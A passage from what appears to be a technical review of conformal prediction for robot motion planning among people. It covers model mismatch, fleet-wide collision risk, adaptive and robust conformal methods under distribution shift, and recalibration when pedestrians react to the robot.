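Premise 5 failed in CARLA, where the mismatch between the car and its model made the slack variables necessary. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) treat this mismatch as another forecast error. They run plans on the real system, record the largest distance between the planned and actual trajectories in each run, and take a conformal quantile $q$ of these distances. A planner that keeps an extra distance $q$ from every obstacle then avoids collisions with the chosen probability.

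The same step extends the collision argument to tracking error. If the robot is within $q$ of its planned position with probability at least $1-\delta_{\text{m}}$, requiring a distance of $C_h+\epsilon+q$ keeps it at least $\epsilon$ from people with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta_{\text{m}}$.

Natraj and colleagues tested their method among stationary obstacles, on a Dubins car that was 5% to 20% slower than its model and on a simulated quadrotor with a learned model and random disturbances. With a 90% target, every plan the planner found for the quadrotor succeeded in practice, compared with about 55% when it ignored the mismatch. The planner found fewer plans as the target rose, because the extra distance used up free space. The theory requires the largest deviation over all feasible plans, but the researchers could try only ten per problem, so their $q$ may be too small. They also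 stress that the probability is an average over many planning problems and does not apply to each one separately.

Replanning makes the mismatch much less serious. A robot that should move at 1 m/s but is 20% slower falls 1.6 m behind an eight-second plan. If it measures its position and replans ten times a second, it is only 2 cm off after each step. The closed-loop proof needs a margin for only this 2 cm, but the larger error further ahead can still leave the robot without a feasible plan.

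Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, go further and check a learned policy when nobody knows the true dynamics. They train a neural network to predict the next state and apply it repeatedly to forecast a trajectory under the policy. Conformal prediction puts a region around each forecast state. Reachability analysis, which works out all the states a system could be in, then checks whether any of these regions overlaps the unsafe states. The researchers repeat this for $N$ random starting states and count the number $|V|$ that pass. Their theorem gives the following lower bound on the probability of a safe run:

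$$
\left(\frac{|V|}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\eta).
$$

The square root accounts for the limited sample of starting states. $\alpha$ is the failure probability of the conformal regions, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sample is misleading.

The method was tested on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, keeping a car in its lane and flying a drone around obstacles. Its own policies were also trained to pass the check. On the pole task, it had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods had one beyond 20 steps, or one second. Two comparison methods matched it on the drone tasks with simpler constraints, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

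The guarantee is weaker than the conformal filter's 99% target. With the values in these experiments ($N=2000$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$), the formula gives at most 83%, even if every starting state passes. The theorem also assumes that the regions have 90% coverage from each individual starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction provides this only on average over starting states. A union bound would avoid the stronger assumption, since the probability of a safe run is at least the share of starting states that pass minus $\alpha$. Ma and colleagues name perfect observation of the system's state as the most important assumption still to remove. Their method therefore addresses premise 5 but relies fully on premise 4.

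### One run and a whole fleet

The strength of a guarantee depends on what its probability applies to, such as a single forecast step or a complete run, as well as on the probability itself. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), about a robot that balances on a ball, guarantees coverage separately for each step of the forecast and notes that covering the whole horizon would require larger radii. The guarantee by Lindemann and colleagues applies to a complete run, but a company with many robots has to consider the probability of a collision across all its runs.

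If 100 robots each make 20 runs a day and every run meets the premises with $\delta=0.01$, the guarantee permits an average of up to 20 collisions a day, or 7,300 a year. If runs are independent and each has a 1% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision in 100 runs is 63%.

The robots also share a calibration set. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and $\delta=0.01$, about 7% of calibration sets give a failure rate above 1.5%. A company that draws such a set installs the same undersized radii in every robot, so adding more robots does not average out the error. The permitted number of collisions then rises to more than 30 a day while the company uses that calibration.

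Limiting the fleet to an average of one collision a year would require a $\delta$ of 1 in 730,000. A finite radius would then require about 730,000 calibration runs even with a single score per run, and about 58 million with the union bound over 80 steps. If the company instead tested the finished system, it would need about 2.2 million runs without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 1 in 730,000.

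## People who move differently from the calibration data

Distribution shift occurs when the behaviour a robot encounters in use differs from the behaviour in the calibration data, as when a robot calibrated on commuters encounters children playing. The robot can cause a shift when people react to it, but so can joggers, school groups or a move to a different site. How much coverage a fixed radius loses depends on how the forecast errors change.

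Suppose that forecast errors follow a bell curve with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, so that a share $e^{-r^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ of them exceeds a radius $r$. If people walk $k$ times as fast as in the calibration data, and the errors grow in proportion, a radius with a miss rate of $\delta$ now has a miss rate of

$$
\delta^{\,1/k^2}.
$$

When people walk 30% faster, a miss rate of 10% rises to 26%, and a miss rate of 1% rises to 6.6%. The relative increase is larger for the stricter radius because that radius depends on the far tail of the errors.

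Some shifts do not push coverage below the target. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports average coverage of 90.9% on five held-out pedestrian scenes, against a target of 90%. On a driving dataset, a radius calibrated on traffic slower than 5 m/s covered 99.8% of faster traffic, because fast vehicles mostly drive straight. The paper tested only this shift from slow to fast traffic, which is not enough to support its conclusion that a change of speed never causes undercoverage. The radius that covers 90% of the fast traffic must be smaller than the slow-traffic radius, so calibrating on fast traffic would cover less than 90% of the slow traffic.

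### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the size of the interval after every forecast, depending on whether it contained the true value. The update is easiest to follow when it acts on the radius $q_t$ itself:

$$
q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta(\text{err}_t-\alpha).
$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$ m, a miss adds 0.045 m to the radius and a hit removes 0.005 m. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the radius holds steady only if about one forecast in ten misses.

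The original method instead adjusts an error level $\alpha_t$, as the adaptive filter by Huriot and colleagues does, and takes the radius from the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) calls the version that adjusts the radius directly "quantile tracking" and shows that the original method is a special case of quantile tracking applied to a transformed score. The two can still behave differently. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, three misses in a row lower $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to −0.035. The original method then returns an infinite radius, which leaves a robot with no feasible plan, whereas quantile tracking would have added 13.5 cm to the radius.

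Like the adaptive filter, neither version needs exchangeability to reach its long-run miss rate. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps shows why:

$$
q_{T+1}-q_1=\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\text{err}_t-\alpha).
$$

If no error can exceed $B$ metres, a radius above $B$ always produces a hit and shrinks again, while a radius below zero always produces a miss and grows. The left-hand side therefore stays bounded, and so does the sum of the coverage errors:

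$$
\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\ \le\ \frac{B+\eta}{\eta T}.
$$

With $B=2$ m and $\eta=0.05$ m, the right-hand side is $41/T$. Over an 80-step run, the bound allows a deviation of 51 percentage points. The bound falls to one point after 4,100 steps, or almost seven minutes at ten steps a second.

The radius also takes time to adjust to a shift. In the example of people who walk 30% faster, suppose that the 90% radius was 0.50 m and should now be 0.65 m. The miss rate has risen to 26%, so the radius at first grows by an average of $0.05\times(0.256-0.1)$, or about 8 mm, per step. Growth slows as the radius approaches the new value. It closes half of the gap in about 1.5 seconds and nine-tenths in about six seconds, by which time the robot may have passed the first of the faster walkers.

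A lower target miss rate makes learning harder still. With $\alpha=0.01$ and the same step size, a hit shrinks the radius by half a millimetre, and 99 hits cancel one miss. A correct radius produces less than one miss in 80 steps on average, so a single run contains very little information about whether the radius is right. A larger step size would make the radius adapt faster, but also swing more when nothing has changed. Gibbs and Candès derived an error bound that is smallest when the step size is proportional to the square root of the speed of the shift, but an engineer doesn't know that speed.

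"Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" reports a test of the method on the daily volatility of twelve stocks, with a 90% coverage target and a step size of 0.005 for updating the error level. It shows results for four stocks on which intervals with a fixed error level clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for which the fixed version lost coverage in the 2008 financial crisis. On all four, the adaptive version's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance, and it also performed well on the other eight. This is good evidence that the update can follow slow shifts, but a two-year window contains about 500 forecasts, far more than an agent would make during a short encounter with a pedestrian.

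### Late scores for distant forecasts

A robot can score a one-step forecast at the next step, but it has to wait seven steps to score a forecast seven steps ahead. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, handle this delay with a time-lagged nonconformity score. For each number of steps ahead $h$, they compare the present position with the forecast made $h$ steps ago:

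$$
R_t^{h}=\lVert y_t-\hat y_{t-h}^{\,h}\rVert .
$$

The planner keeps a separate error level and radius for each forecast horizon $h$, and updates them as soon as it can compare the old forecast with what happened. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) uses the same kind of delayed feedback.

The robot applies the resulting radius to its current forecast, but the newest score comes from a forecast made $h$ steps earlier. For a forecast seven steps ahead at ten steps a second, this delay is only 0.7 seconds. The longest forecast that Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested on pedestrian recordings was 4.8 seconds, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 7 m in that time before the robot can measure the error. The radius is therefore slowest to adjust for the longest forecasts, which also have the largest errors.

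### Choosing the step size while running

In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) avoid choosing a single step size by running several copies of the update in parallel, each with a different step size. They call this method dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI). Their experiments used eight step sizes, doubling from 0.001 to 0.128.

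After each observation, DtACI finds the error level $\beta_t$ at which the interval would only just have contained the true value. A copy that had used the level $\alpha_t^i$ receives the loss

$$
\ell(\beta_t,\alpha_t^i)=\alpha(\beta_t-\alpha_t^i)-\min(0,\ \beta_t-\alpha_t^i).
$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, a copy whose level was 0.08 too low, which makes its interval too large, gets a loss of 0.008. A copy whose level was 0.08 too high gets 0.072, nine times as much. DtACI reduces each copy's weight according to its loss, then divides a small share of the total weight equally among all copies. A copy with a large step size, which does poorly while nothing changes, can therefore regain weight soon after a sudden change. The final error level is the weighted average of the copies' levels.

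In simulations with jumps of different sizes, a competing method that gave old and recent losses similar weight was slow to raise its step size when the jumps grew and never lowered it when they shrank. DtACI adjusted in both directions. DtACI did slightly worse than the competing methods on data that did not shift, because its step size is never zero.

Gibbs and Candès also bound the average loss over any time window of a chosen length, which is more useful for a robot than a bound over its whole operating life. They tuned the weights for windows of 500 steps. At ten steps a second, that is 50 seconds, or about six of the eight-second runs in the filter experiment.

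### Proportional-integral calibration

Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the problem as one for a PID controller, the standard device that keeps a quantity such as a room's temperature at a set value. Its three parts are proportional, integral and derivative control. Here the quantity is the miss rate, and the controller acts on it by changing the radius. Quantile tracking is the proportional part. The integral part adds a correction that depends on the accumulated excess of misses, $E_t=\sum_{i\le t}(\text{err}_i-\alpha)$:

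$$
K\tan\!\left(\frac{E_t\,\log t}{t\,C_{\text{sat}}}\right),
$$

where $K$ sets the size of the correction and $C_{\text{sat}}$ sets how soon it becomes steep. Take $K=0.2$ m, $C_{\text{sat}}=1$ and a target of 10%. After seven misses in 20 steps, the excess is five and the correction is 0.19 m. After twelve misses it is 2.7 m, and after thirteen the argument of the tangent passes $\pi/2$ and the method sets the correction to infinity. The integral part thus tolerates ordinary bad luck and reacts violently to a long series of misses. It guarantees the long-run miss rate even when the errors have no upper limit, but the price is that infinite radii are possible again.

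Angelopoulos and colleagues replace the derivative part with a second model that forecasts the next error from patterns in earlier ones. They tested the full controller on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a target coverage of 80%. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the official ensemble's intervals missed in eight of ten weeks, while the controller's missed in three. The second model had learned from forecast errors in other states, where the wave arrived at about the same time, so this result is not evidence for the proportional and integral parts alone. A robot might similarly enlarge everyone's disc when several people in view have started to run.

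How a controller responds to a sudden change still depends on its settings, so *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several PID controllers. *CoCoNav* (2026) applies the proportional-integral update to navigation in crowds.

### A drone that dodges a frisbee

Dixit and colleagues use adaptive intervals in a model predictive controller. Before making each new plan, the controller scores its old forecasts and updates the interval radii. The method needs no calibration set because it computes all its errors from the trajectory it is currently observing.

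Their theorem applies to a single fixed learning rate $\gamma$. If the controller finds a feasible plan at every step, the average probability of satisfying the safety constraint over $T$ steps is at least

$$
1-\delta-\frac{\delta_0+\gamma}{T\gamma},
$$

where $\delta_0$ is the starting error level. With $\delta=\delta_0=\gamma=0.05$ and $T=100$, this is 93%. As in the closed-loop proof by Lindemann and colleagues, only the one-step intervals enter the argument. The problem that Dixit and colleagues set out to solve asks for a probability of at least $1-\delta$ at each time, and the theorem delivers it only as an average over time.

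In simulation, the planner steered a drone that had to avoid a frisbee thrown from various positions, with varying speed and spin. The controller ran 20 times a second and planned ten steps, or half a second, ahead. It used ten learning rates in parallel and the last 30 measurements of the frisbee. The comparison methods were an earlier planner that estimates uncertainty by bootstrap resampling of its data and one that assumes Gaussian errors from a Kalman filter. Each value of $\delta$ was tested in 1,000 simulations.

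| Source of the uncertainty regions | Feasible, $\delta=0.025$ | Avoided if feasible | Feasible, $\delta=0.05$ | Avoided if feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 83.8% | 99.2% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Gaussian, Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 97.6% | 100% |

The adaptive planner kept the drone, on average, only 55% to 64% as far from the frisbee as the Gaussian planner did. Dixit and colleagues present this as the main benefit, because the drone makes a smaller detour. But the adaptive planner also had no feasible plan in 16% to 19% of the simulations, and the theorem excludes these runs by assumption. At $\delta=0.025$, it found feasible plans and avoided the frisbee in 83% of all runs, compared with 97% for the Gaussian planner. The researchers attribute the failures to sudden changes in the size of the regions when the learning rate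 is too large, and suggest adding backup controllers.

The experiment is also a limited test of distribution shift. The forecast errors changed during a throw because a linear predictor was forecasting a nonlinear flight, but the way the frisbee flew did not change from one day to the next. In a separate test on a double pendulum, the one-step intervals missed 0.9% to 2.4% of positions although the target allowed 10%, so adaptation does not always make the regions as small as the target allows.

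### Misses that come at the wrong time

A long-run miss rate of 10% doesn't limit when the misses happen. The radius in the earlier example grows by 0.045 m after a miss and shrinks by 0.005 m after a hit. If a robot in a corridor passes a doorway every tenth step, someone could step out each time and the forecast could miss them each time, while the nine easy forecasts in between are all hits. The radius would then return to the same value after every cycle, so the update would never correct the doorway misses, even though the miss rate would be exactly on target.

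The intervals can also miss the same people every time, as in the earlier example where they cover only the larger of two groups. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (2024) describes this problem for a street with sober and drunk pedestrians.

A method can meet the coverage target without using the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm that uses the largest possible radius for 90% of the steps and a radius of zero for the rest. A robot using it would stand still when the radius is largest and ignore everyone when it is zero. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) explains that such examples exist because the proof for adaptive conformal inference uses only the feedback loop and the rule that the set is empty at one extreme and includes everything at the other, so the sets in between can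 be completely random.

These examples show how weak the guarantee is, though a sensible predictor will usually do much better. Gibbs and Candès discuss the objection, which they credit to Osbert Bastani and colleagues, that good coverage may come from errors in opposite directions cancelling out. They reply that DtACI did not show this behaviour in their experiments. Their bounds over short windows also rule out persistent swings, but only if the data change slowly enough and the window is long enough for the bound to be informative.

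Another reply is to use a stricter measure. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) add up the absolute gap between actual and target coverage at each step, given everything observed so far. An algorithm that alternates between empty and infinite sets does badly on this measure. Their algorithm keeps its radius fixed while it monitors recent misses. If the miss rate is too far from its target to be chance, the algorithm discards its old calibration data. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm of its kind can have a smaller total gap in the worst case.

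This stronger result requires successive errors to be independent, but errors in forecasting the same person from one moment to the next are not. Detection can also be slow. Liang and colleagues declare a shift when the number of misses over $m$ steps differs from the expected number by more than a threshold multiplied by $\sqrt m$. In their theorem, the threshold is at least $24\sqrt{\log 4}\approx 28$. With a target miss rate of 10%, even an unbroken series of misses would take almost 1,000 steps to reach it, or more than a minute and a half at ten steps a second. A robot would need a lower threshold and have to accept more false alarms.

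*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that tight control of the long-run average can itself make coverage worse at individual moments. If the radius is exactly right and misses are independent with probability 0.1, the number of misses in $T$ steps has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt T$. Over a million steps, about 28 hours of driving, the standard deviation is 300 misses. Quantile tracking with the numbers used above holds the deviation to 41. It can only do this by moving the radius away from its correct value, and after a period with fewer misses than expected by chance, it makes the radius too small.

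Gui and colleagues describe the strictness of the control by an exponent $\beta$: the long-run miss rate may differ from its target by at most a constant times $T^{-\beta}$. When the data do not shift, the smallest total coverage gap that an algorithm can guarantee grows as

$$
T^{\max\{1/2,\ \beta\}}.
$$

Up to $\beta=1/2$, the long-run constraint adds nothing to the rate at which ordinary split conformal prediction accumulates gaps, but above that value the constraint dominates. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has $\beta=1$, so its average gap per step does not shrink to zero however long it runs. An algorithm that follows split conformal prediction and intervenes only when the long-run limit would otherwise fail achieves the best rate. However, its limit is looser, and it responds more slowly to a real shift because split conformal prediction gives old errors as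 much weight as recent ones.

None of these replies turns the long-run average into a guarantee for one run. Multiplying the bound by Dixit and colleagues by $T$ shows that the expected number of unsafe steps in a run is at most

$$
T\delta+1+\frac{\delta_0}{\gamma}.
$$

This is greater than 1 for all values of $\delta$ and $\gamma$, so a union bound cannot give a useful limit on the probability of a collision. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit for a whole path by applying the union bound to the path's safety checks, but this needs a coverage guarantee for every check. A fixed calibration set can provide that guarantee if the data are exchangeable, while adaptive updates guarantee only average coverage.

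### Enlarging the intervals in advance

Robust conformal prediction keeps the guarantee for a single run by making the intervals large enough before the robot starts. The engineer chooses a distance $r$ and requires coverage for every error distribution within $r$ of the calibration distribution. The result depends on how the engineer measures distance.

One version allows two kinds of change. Every error may grow by up to $\varepsilon$, and a share $\rho$ of the errors may change by any amount. With $n$ calibration scores, the robust radius is

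$$
C^{\text{rob}}=\text{Quantile}_{1-\beta+\rho}\bigl(R^{(1)},\dots,R^{(n)}\bigr)+\varepsilon,
\qquad
\beta=\delta+\frac{\delta-\rho-2}{n}.
$$

For $n=1000$, $\delta=0.1$, $\rho=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ m, the interval's radius is the 952nd smallest calibration error plus 10 cm. Without the allowance for a shift, it would be the 901st smallest error.

If none of the original errors exceeded 1 m, no error grows by more than 0.3 m when people walk 30% faster. Setting $\varepsilon=0.3$ m and $\rho=0$ raises the radius from 0.50 m to about 0.80 m, although 0.65 m would be enough. The coverage holds from the first step, while the adaptive radius caught up only after several seconds of extra misses. Arbitrary changes are much harder to allow for, because the formula gives a finite radius only if $\rho$ is smaller than $\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, an engineer cannot allow for even 1% of people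 behaving in a completely new way.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the necessary allowance by making the calibration data more like the robot's current environment. The method assumes that an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, describes the shift. A diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by gradually removing noise, learns how the forecast errors depend on this quantity. In a new environment, the robot measures the quantity, generates synthetic errors to match, and computes a radius from them. The robust allowance then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic errors and the real ones.

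The method scores each run by its largest error. If the chosen distance is large enough and the planner always finds a feasible plan, the robot stays safe for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Rahaman and colleagues used an ORCA simulator to model one robot and two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. They created ten shifted environments in which the obstacles moved 0.05 m/s faster than in the original calibration data. The obstacles' goals lay 3 cm further to the side in each successive environment. The observable quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed during a short initial period. They trained the diffusion model on five of the environments, and the other five were new to it.

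The researchers compared four ways of setting the radius, with a target coverage of 90%. Fixed calibration data, as in the planner by Lindemann and colleagues, led to frequent safety violations when the robot planned only once. Synthetic errors without a robust allowance also led to violations. The two robust versions, one using a distance estimated from test data and the other a calculated bound, kept the target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments. Replanning at every step reduced collisions for the other methods too, even where their coverage had fallen.

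Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step without the synthetic data and less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough because their limit was one second, but the simulator's time step was an eighth of a second. A robot could generate the errors once at the start if the observed quantity stays the same.

Choosing the distance is harder. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this requires some prior knowledge of the shift. They estimate the distance from a few trajectories recorded in the new conditions or, if there are none, from recordings in similar conditions. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the accepted failure probability does not include that risk. Their test also suits the method well, since the sideways speed that the robot measures is closely related to the change in the goals. By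 contrast, if a campus fills with people looking at their phones, the traffic density may not change, and a model that uses only density will generate the same errors as before.

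## People who react to the robot

A safety filter can cause a distribution shift, as can outside changes such as the arrival of faster walkers. The size of the conformal interval affects the robot's path, and the path affects how people around it move. Their movements then determine how large the interval should have been. Binny and Dixit call this an endogenous distribution shift. It violates the second premise of the collision guarantee, that the robot does not change how people move.

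In *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor* (2018), pedestrians near a moving robot changed their direction and speed. *PeRoI* (2025), a dataset of encounters between pedestrians and a robot, includes people who avoid the robot, ignore it or are drawn towards it. Because these reactions differ, a more cautious robot could make some people easier to forecast and others harder.

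Suppose an engineer records 1,000 encounters in a station hall between people and an unfiltered robot that cuts close past them, and many of the people step aside. The engineer computes a radius from the prediction errors in these recordings and switches on the filter. The same commuters cross the hall the next day, but the robot now swings wide or stops. Some people who would have stepped aside walk straight on, and others hesitate because they cannot tell where the robot is going. Because people are reacting to different robot behaviour, the new trajectories are not exchangeable with the recorded ones, and the rank argument no longer applies. More recordings of the unfiltered robot would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong error distribution. Recordings of the filtered robot would give the right radius for that filter, but installing the new radius would change the robot's behaviour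 again.

The problem can arise even without people. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs a system on a line that must not cross zero. The system's model has the direction of the controls backwards, so a positive command moves the system away from zero in the model but towards it in reality. The controller used for calibration always gives a command of −0.3, which happens to be safe. The model errors under this controller over two seconds give a conformal margin of 1.34 at a 10% failure probability. A control barrier function with this margin then commands a strong push in the direction that is safe according to the model, and the system crosses zero in every run. The example is deliberately extreme, but the calibration was done correctly, and using its result made the system unsafe.

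### Close and distant encounters

Strawn and colleagues state the premise as an assumption and argue that it holds approximately in many applications. The neighbours in their simulator do react to the robot, because they all follow CADRL, which steers around other agents and is a predecessor of GA3C-CADRL. Strawn and colleagues therefore checked whether interaction affected the forecast errors. They sorted test trajectories by the smallest distance between any two agents: under 1.5 m, 1.5 to 2.5 m, 2.5 to 3.5 m, and 3.5 m or more. For each group, they plotted histograms of the errors one, four and seven steps ahead.

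The histograms of the three closer groups looked nearly identical. The most distant group's histogram looked different, which the researchers attributed partly to that group having fewer trajectories. They concluded that interaction caused no significant distribution shift.

The similar histograms are evidence that the predictor is about as accurate in close encounters as in moderately distant ones. But the comparison varies the distance between agents, not the robot's controller. If the filter made every neighbour hesitate, errors could grow equally in all the groups and the histograms would still match. The smallest distance also depends partly on how agents react. A neighbour who swerves early to avoid the robot ends up in a more distant group, so that group may contain some of the strongest reactions.

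Histograms are also a poor way to examine the few largest errors, which the radius depends on when the failure probability is 1%. If the miss rate rose from 1% to 3%, only two more errors in a hundred would exceed the radius, which is hard to see in a plot of the whole distribution.

In 1,000 further runs from the same experiments, with four agents and the filter on, Strawn and colleagues found that the conformal intervals contained the true positions 99% of the time. This result is more relevant because it measures coverage while the neighbours were reacting to the filtered robot, and it suggests that any shift was small in this simulator. However, the figure is rounded to a whole percentage point, and Strawn and colleagues do not specify whether it counts single positions or complete runs. A direct test would run each simulated scene twice from the same starting positions, once with the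 filter and once without, and compare the largest forecast errors.

### Recalibrating until the radius settles

An obvious response is to recalibrate after each change. Suppose that when the robot uses a radius of $q$ metres, people move in such a way that the radius it needs is

$$
R(q)=0.3+0.5\,q .
$$

An engineer who starts with a radius of zero finds that the robot needs 0.30 m. People behave differently once the robot uses that radius, so it then needs 0.45 m, and in the next round 0.525 m. Each round halves the remaining gap to 0.6 m, which is a fixed point: a robot using a radius of 0.6 m needs exactly 0.6 m. Every radius below that is too small for the behaviour it causes, so the robot runs with less than the promised coverage in every round.

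The slope of 0.5 means that the needed radius grows by 0.5 m for each metre added to the radius in use. If the slope is 1.2, the same procedure gives radii of 0.30, 0.66, 1.09 and 1.61 m and never converges, because each increase causes a larger one, until the robot has no room to move.

The slope can also be negative. If people step aside mainly when the robot comes close, and the predictor does not expect this, a larger radius improves the forecasts by keeping the robot farther away. For example, $R(q)=0.9-0.5q$ has the same fixed point of 0.6 m. An engineer who cautiously starts at 1.2 m correctly measures small errors, because people have no reason to react at that distance, and concludes that 0.30 m is enough. But at 0.30 m the robot passes close to people, they step aside, and the required radius rises to 0.75 m.

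Binny and Dixit turn repeated recalibration into an algorithm. The robot starts without a margin, collects a batch of trajectories, calibrates, and runs again with the new radius. To avoid large jumps, they move only part of the way to each newly calibrated radius $\hat q$:

$$
q_{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\,q_{\text{old}}+\gamma\,\hat q .
$$

The loop stops when the radius hardly changes. With a slope of −1.2 and no smoothing, the radius swings more widely after each recalibration. Smoothing with $\gamma=0.8$ changes the effective slope to $0.2-0.8\times1.2=-0.76$, so the oscillation shrinks and the radius converges. Smoothing does not help when the slope is +1.2, because the effective slope is still 1.16.

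Their convergence theorem uses two sensitivities. $L_{\text{MPC}}$ limits how far the distribution of trajectories can move for each metre of change in the radius, and $L_{\text{CP}}$ limits how far the calibrated radius can move in response. If

$$
L_{\text{MPC}}\,L_{\text{CP}}<1,
$$

each round brings the distributions closer together, and the process converges to a unique fixed point. At that point, the calibrated radius matches the behaviour it causes and has the usual coverage. The product plays the role of the slope in the example.

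Binny and Dixit argue that $L_{\text{CP}}$ is at most 1 under mild conditions, but this depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the trajectories to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that 9.5% of people have a forecast error of 1 m and everyone else has an error of 0.2 m, so the 90% radius is 0.2 m. If another 1% of people change to an error of 1 m, the average change is only 8 mm, but the radius grows by 0.8 m, which is 100 times as much. The bound can therefore fail when a few people change their behaviour sharply, even if the average change is tiny.

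### Tests with two and three vehicles

Binny and Dixit tested the algorithm on simulated vehicles that start on a circle and have to cross it. One version keeps the same trajectory predictor throughout, and another retrains it every round. They compared both with a single calibration that used as many trajectories as the iterative versions used over four rounds. With two vehicles, only one used conformal intervals, and the target miss rate was 15%. With three vehicles, all three did, and the target was 10%. A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

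| Method | Two vehicles: missed positions | Collisions | Success | Three vehicles: missed positions | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervals | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Iterative | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Iterative, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

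When the intervals were calibrated only once, they were far too large with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, they were much too small and missed four times as many positions as allowed. An engineer therefore cannot correct for the robot's influence just by slightly enlarging every radius.

The abstract's improvement in success of "up to 9.6%" is the relative gain from 88.5% to 97.0% with three vehicles, a rise of 8.5 percentage points. That gain came from the version that retrained the predictor. Recalibration alone greatly improved coverage with three vehicles, but its success rate was 87.5%, no better than with a single calibration.

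Some earlier rounds were less safe than the final one. With two vehicles and a fixed predictor, 42.5% of the test runs ended in a collision in the initial round, which used no intervals. The first calibrated radius reduced this to zero, the second raised it to 6.5%, and the rate then fell to 2.5% and 0.5%. This pattern resembles the example with a negative slope, in which a large radius produces data that make the next radius too small. Collisions in a simulator harm no one, but a robot that learned its radius this way among people would cause real collisions while collecting its data.

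The process did not always settle. With three vehicles and a fixed predictor, the algorithm met its stopping rule after four rounds, but the radii started to change again when Binny and Dixit let it continue. They describe the fixed point as unstable. The radii swung more with less smoothing, and the second round gave better results than the fourth. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that the radius has converged.

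### Calibrating against simulated people

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, move the loop of planning and calibration inside the robot's planner. The robot first plans as if the forecasts were exact. It then simulates how people would react to this plan, calibrates on the resulting forecast errors, and plans again with the new radii. After a fixed number of rounds, it carries out the latest plan. The simulated people follow ORCA and have randomly varied goals. Using simulation lets the robot fit the radius to the current scene without exposing real people to the discarded plans.

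In 100 simulated scenes with ten people, Huang and colleagues compared this method with intervals calibrated in advance on crowds without a robot. They measured how often a person stayed inside all five intervals of a forecast, which covers 1.25 seconds. This coverage was 93% with three rounds of the interactive method and 85% with the fixed intervals, both above the guaranteed minimum of 75%. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 scenes with the interactive method and 99 with the fixed intervals, so the better coverage had no visible effect on safety.

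The researchers found that one round worked about as well as three or ten. They suspect this is because ORCA controlled the people in both the robot's internal simulation and the test. The robot was therefore calibrating against an almost perfect model of the people it would meet. Real pedestrians may stop to look at a robot or walk towards it, which ORCA agents never do.

The guarantee by Huang and colleagues applies if the loop has converged, so that the last plan causes the same behaviour as the one before, and if the planner has a feasible solution. The probability that the plan avoids all $N$ people over $H$ steps is then at least

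$$
1-\alpha N H ,
$$

where $\alpha$ is the failure probability for one person at one step. With $\alpha=0.05$, ten people and five steps, this is −1.5, so the bound is empty. Guaranteeing 90% would require $\alpha=0.002$ and larger discs. The method also counts the errors of everyone in a simulated scene as separate calibration examples, although these errors depend on each other. The 93% coverage is a valid measurement for this simulator, but the theorem does not explain it.

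### Limiting how far people's paths can move

The methods above may give the robot a wrong radius until they converge. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) aims for safety in every episode by limiting in advance how much a change in the robot's behaviour can affect people.

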